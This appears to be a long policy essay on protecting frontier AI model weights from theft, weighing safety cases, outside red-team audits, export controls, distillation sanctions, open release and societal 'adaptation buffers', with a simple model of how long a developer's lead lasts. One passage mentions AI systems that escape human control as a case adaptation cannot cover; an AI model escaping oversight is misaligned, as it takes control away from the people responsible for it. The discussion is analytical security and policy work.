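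Another approach is for the developer to write a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's offshore oil industry has had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster. An AI developer might argue in one that nobody can steal its model weights in less than five years, because hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day. The evidence would include measurements of the limit. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, for instance that an administrator cannot raise the limit. A red team could then start with an administrator's access and try to raise it, which is a much better use of twelve weeks than looking for any way in.

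Safety cases can become paperwork too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A developer that writes its own case is also tempted to assume its conclusion, and has a commercial reason to do so, so somebody outside the company has to be free to reject the argument.

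Outsiders need deep access to assess a developer's security well. RAND rated the leading developers without seeing their internal systems, and Anthropic could object to the rating for that reason. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from the company Cathedral would work alongside its own teams to challenge its defenses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that four days later OpenAI announced Hacktron would test its connections to outside services. That is a sensible response to July's breach. Testers with this kind of help spend less time getting in and can examine weaknesses that an outside attacker might take months to find.

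A developer that hires its testers can usually decide what they examine and what they publish, and testers who hope for more work have a reason not to press too hard. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested a partial remedy for cloud companies, in which CISA would check every year which recommended safeguards each major provider to the government had adopted and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer. For AI developers, the published results could also include which testers attacked the company that year, how long they had, what help they received and which targets were off limits. Outsiders need these details to judge a clean result, and publishing them would not help a thief much.

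## Whether securing weights prevents proliferation

Even if a developer passes every audit, withstands every red team and never loses a copy of its weights, others might have a model with the same capabilities within a year. Whether the developer's security has failed in that case depends on what it was meant to achieve, and policy documents often conflate three aims.

Prevention keeps a capability from ever spreading beyond the people who first had it. Delay makes it spread later. Denial keeps it from particular actors, such as terrorist groups or a rival state. Security that holds a rival back by six months achieves delay but not prevention. Denial can work for years while a dozen companies have the capability, as long as none of them lets those actors use it.

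### Which aim each policy states

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, extended them to model weights. In its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS described the purpose as building a secure and trusted technology ecosystem. The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule was meant to control the spread of advanced AI while promoting its benefits. The rule therefore aimed to keep the technology from rivals while allowing allies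 to have it.

The rule never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officers not to enforce the requirements due to begin on May 15, 2025, and promised a replacement.

Even if the license requirement had been in force, it would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would have ignored it. The threshold would also have become outdated. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the rule would not have covered their weights.

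*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tracking chips, protecting weights and building safeguards into models to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For rival great powers, it relies instead on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any other state's bid to dominate through AI. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

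That deterrent works only if states can monitor and disrupt each other's AI projects. An SL5 data center would be much harder to spy on or sabotage covertly, so building one could weaken the deterrent. Physical strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss, would still be possible. A government that adopted their strategy would have a strong reason to keep the weights from criminals and terrorists, but less reason to pay for protection against OC5.

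Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also aims at denial, but which actors it aims to keep out depends on what a model can do. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, and security roughly at SL4 for one that could replace the few experts able to develop new kinds. It also recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, with the aim of keeping out even teams backed by top states.

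Those last two recommendations do not fit together well, because RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's standard operations, not its top-priority ones. The question has also become urgent, because Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing of November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models, and the security reviews reported in December rated the company at or just below SL3.

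The confusion about aims also extends to US chip controls. Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for. She thought people could support them simply because they would hurt China, without agreeing on how to tell whether they were working.

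### How long exclusive possession lasts

A simple model shows how much delay weight security can buy. A developer has exclusive possession of a capability from the day it finishes a model until someone else gets the same capability. This lasts until the earliest of four events:

exclusive possession = min(theft, distillation, replication, open release).

Each term is the number of months until that event. Open release means somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. Perfect weight security removes the first term and leaves the other three unchanged.

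| Theft would take | Earliest other route | Exclusive possession without weight security | With perfect weight security | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Replication, month 9 | 1 month | 9 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | Open release, month 4 | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | Open release, month 4 | 4 months | 4 months | None |

The numbers are invented, but the middle row is closer to current conditions than the top one, since measurements in 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to eight months behind the leaders. Imperfect security also helps. If it made the thief take three months instead of one, the developer would gain two months in either of the first two rows.

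In reality nobody knows when a theft would happen, or whether it would happen at all. Suppose that the other three routes together take six months on average, that theft would take *m* months on average, and that each is as likely to happen in one week as in the next. The average length of exclusive possession is then

1 / (1/*m* + 1/6) months.

If theft would take one month on average, exclusive possession lasts about 0.9 months, and perfect security adds about five months. If theft would take ten years on average, exclusive possession lasts 5.7 months, and perfect security adds about nine days. The average delay from securing weights therefore depends heavily on how likely theft would be without that security, which outsiders cannot observe.

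Weight security can be worthwhile even if it preserves an average of only nine days of lead, because it works like insurance. In that example, most developers would lose nothing to thieves, while a few would lose months of their lead at once.

### What the model leaves out

A follower's model rarely catches up in every capability at once. A distilled model might match the original at writing code in month 3 and at long research tasks in month 12. For a particular danger, such as the hacking of power companies, the important date is when the follower's model becomes good enough to do the harm, which could be well before it catches up in general.

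The model also treats everyone other than the developer as a single actor. A major state might be able to use all four routes. A small terrorist group without skilled hackers or large numbers of chips can only wait for an open release, or for someone to pass on a stolen copy. An intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so a successful theft might give the capability to only one more state, while an open release makes it available to everyone. If the aim is to deny terrorists a capability, a rival company's decision to publish its own weights could matter more than the security of the original developer's. The exception is a stolen copy that leaks, as the hacking tools attributed to the National Security Agency did in 2016.

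The biggest omission is repeated theft. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months. A thief who copies each one a month after completion is one model behind for the first month and level with the developer for the next three. A rival who needs nine months to replicate each model is always two or three models behind. Blocking a single theft therefore gains the developer some months, while removing a spy who can steal every model restores a lead of two or three models.

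### The case for securing weights anyway

Toner (2026) described weights as the highest-priority intellectual property for AI companies to protect in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can modify it or build on it, whereas distillation supplies only training data.

Theft also gives the capability to actors who could never have trained the model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state with good spies and a modest data center could go from having no advanced AI to having some of the best in the world.

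Models can lose their safeguards without having their weights stolen, so that loss is a weaker argument for securing weights than it may seem. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections, and anyone can remove many of the safeguards from an open-weight model. Weight theft stands out because it is fast and the copy is complete.

A few months can matter a great deal when a capability is new. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about a month with Mythos Preview. A state that had stolen the model the day it was finished could have spent the same month looking for flaws to exploit. Even the three-month gain in the middle row of the table could determine whether defenders or attackers search first.

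Weight security is even more valuable for models that a company never sells. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Customers cannot distill a model they cannot access, and rivals can learn less from one they cannot try. Theft is therefore the most direct way to get it. thezvi thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole this model and criticizes Anthropic for still leaving states outside the scope of its protections.

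The large size of weights files is less reassuring than it once was. In April 2026, as Toner told the senators, hackers took four terabytes of data, about the size of a large weights file, from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers. Mercor was not guarding weights and may not have capped outgoing data, but the breach shows that thieves can steal this much data from a company in the AI industry.

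### What Soviet espionage suggests

The Soviet theft of the American atomic bomb design gives some idea of how much time stealing a strategic technology can save. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Holloway (1994) estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that it could have built a bomb without this intelligence by 1951 or 1952, a saving of about two years. Soviet designers did test a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own in 1951.

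The stolen design did not save the Soviet Union more time because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Holloway thinks the supply of uranium determined the pace more than anything else. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen information, which could have been wrong or planted.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with American weapon designers. It argues that their work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and that documents alone cannot fully pass on. It suggests that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Britain's experience fits the argument. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took almost six years to get from its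 January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. Britain also spent far less than the United States had, so tacit knowledge does not explain the whole delay.

Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a working bomb that the thief can copy at almost no cost than like stealing a bomb design. The weights are the finished product rather than instructions for making it, and they already reflect whatever skill the engineers used in training, including skill they could not have put into words. The thief needs chips and people who can run the model, but doesn't have to learn how to train it.

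The Soviet case is a better guide to the theft of algorithmic insights than to the theft of weights. A stolen training technique, like a stolen bomb design, helps only those who have the materials and the people to use it, and they may still need months of trial and error to make it work. An estimate based on Fuchs therefore probably understates how much time a weight thief saves at the start, although two years is also far longer than most AI models stay near the frontier.

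A lack of tacit knowledge could still hinder some uses of a stolen model. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and hands-on know-how. A model can make information easier to get, but an attacker would still need the rest. Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to hacking because an AI agent can do much of the work itself.

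The comparison also fails for the treaties and inspections that came after the bomb. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it had a physical bottleneck, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips can play the same role. Toner disagrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is like this because, by her estimate, it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip.

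### Using the delay to adapt

Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. The first kind covers whatever the best models are at the time, and those stay expensive to train. The second tries to contain one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid, and that level becomes cheaper to reach every year. She thinks denying a fixed capability indefinitely would become both ineffective and oppressive, because the government would have to control more and more people and equipment.

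She proposes treating the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and that capability's general spread as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what is coming and can prepare. Governments could help power and water companies rebuild their security, plan for recovery after large attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, and argued that controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

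In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan called nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, a country that relied on the chokepoint has no other defense in place.

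Their best precedent is software security. Tools that automatically find flaws at a scale no person could match have been freely available for years. Defenders could use them too, and often knew their own systems better than attackers did, so the tools became a standard part of defense. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete. The essay itself describes a rough transition, in which teenagers could at one point bring down leading websites, and many hospitals, schools and small agencies still lack the staff to use such tools.

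Project Glasswing has tested an adaptation buffer in practice, since Anthropic gave defenders a powerful model and withheld it from everyone else. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in cyber capability puts the open-weight model GLM-5.3 at roughly the level of the best models in March or April, when Mythos Preview was new. According to ai.rud.is, GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. The buffer may therefore have lasted little more than half a year. Defenders gained something from the delay, but far from enough, because by early November Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers.

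Biology may need a much longer buffer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a July 2026 company statement that attackers could have a strong advantage in biology. In his view, models might help people weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, six months of warning would not be enough, and the case for longer denial is stronger than Toner allows. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments can start screening and monitoring now, before any model has the capability. That is good advice whether or not Amodei is right, but those measures may not be enough.

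Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience also needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all three. They see that as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. A skeptic could fairly reply that a few companies can secure their weights sooner than thousands of utilities can replace their equipment.

Toner makes similar concessions. She doubts adaptation would succeed if AI advanced so fast that several new dangers arrived within a few years, and she does not propose it for AI systems that escape human control. She also supports limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private. Her proposal therefore gives developers a reason to secure their weights, so that defenders have more time to prepare.

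Extra time helps defenders even when it is too short for them to finish preparing. Suppose power companies need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack. If a hostile state steals the model after one month, the companies are exposed for 11 months. If weight security holds and the state has to wait for an open release after four months, they are exposed for eight. But if the companies do nothing in the meantime, they are just as vulnerable at four months as at one, and the security has only postponed the harm.

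### Policies on the other routes

Securing weights can delay proliferation only until the next-fastest route succeeds, so a government that wants a longer delay has to act on several routes at once. Recent US proposals have concentrated on distillation, in which a company extracts a model's capabilities by collecting its answers. This is the main concern of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on April 22, 2026.

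Under the bill, according to Just Security, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible for the attacks and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List, which restricts what US firms may export to it. The president could also choose to freeze a company's assets. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president could offer not to freeze the assets if the company stopped its attacks. When the article was published, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

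The annual findings might be the most valuable part, because outsiders still do not know how much distillation has contributed to any Chinese developer's models. A published assessment could show which firms depend on it and which merely use it.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends escalating in phases. The US government would first add the Chinese companies involved to the Entity List, then restrict cloud computing and sanction individuals, and block the companies from the US financial system only if the distillation continued. The article acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and notes that some listed Chinese firms have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

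Zhipu's history is a reason to expect little from the Entity List alone. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025. In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, then one of the strongest open-weight models, and was collecting answers from Claude that same month. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but it did not stop the company from developing a competitive model.

Chip controls can plausibly limit who replicates frontier models by training their own, because training takes enormous clusters. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025, compared with China's 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. The controls are much less useful for denying a fixed capability to a small group because, as Toner puts it, no export control will stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

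The US government has also tried to deny access directly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. When a company can't quickly tell which users an order covers, the order can easily lead it to cut off everyone.

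Open release is politically the hardest route to close. In July 2026 the Trump administration defended open-weight models while threatening Chinese companies over large-scale covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The administration thus objects to covert distillation rather than to publishing weights, but a model built without distillation could be just as dangerous once anyone can download it.

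In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead. This may sensibly reduce reliance on a rival's software, but it would do nothing to stop proliferation, because terrorists and foreign intelligence services could still download the models. Amodei objected in July to banning US businesses from using them for the same reason, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies.

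Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such tests address the danger more directly, because a developer can withhold the weights of a model that fails, but nobody can recall them once they are published. The tests would have to apply in China too, which requires Beijing's agreement. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* objects that a rich company could absorb the cost of Anthropic's proposals far more easily than a small open-source team could. Exempting less capable models, which Amodei favors, would meet much of that objection.

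Closing these other routes would increase the incentive to steal weights. In the earlier example, an open release in month 4 limited the gain from perfect weight security to three months. If chip controls, sanctions and restraint about publishing delayed the earliest alternative to month 12, the gain would rise to 11 months, as would the time a thief could save by stealing the model in month 1. Anthropic anticipates this effect in its August risk report, according to ai.rud.is. It also expects protection to get harder as it adds computing from providers with uneven security and as models improve faster than defenses. A government that closed the other routes without helping developers secure their weights would raise the reward for a kind of theft that, by Anthropic's account, no leading developer can yet prevent.
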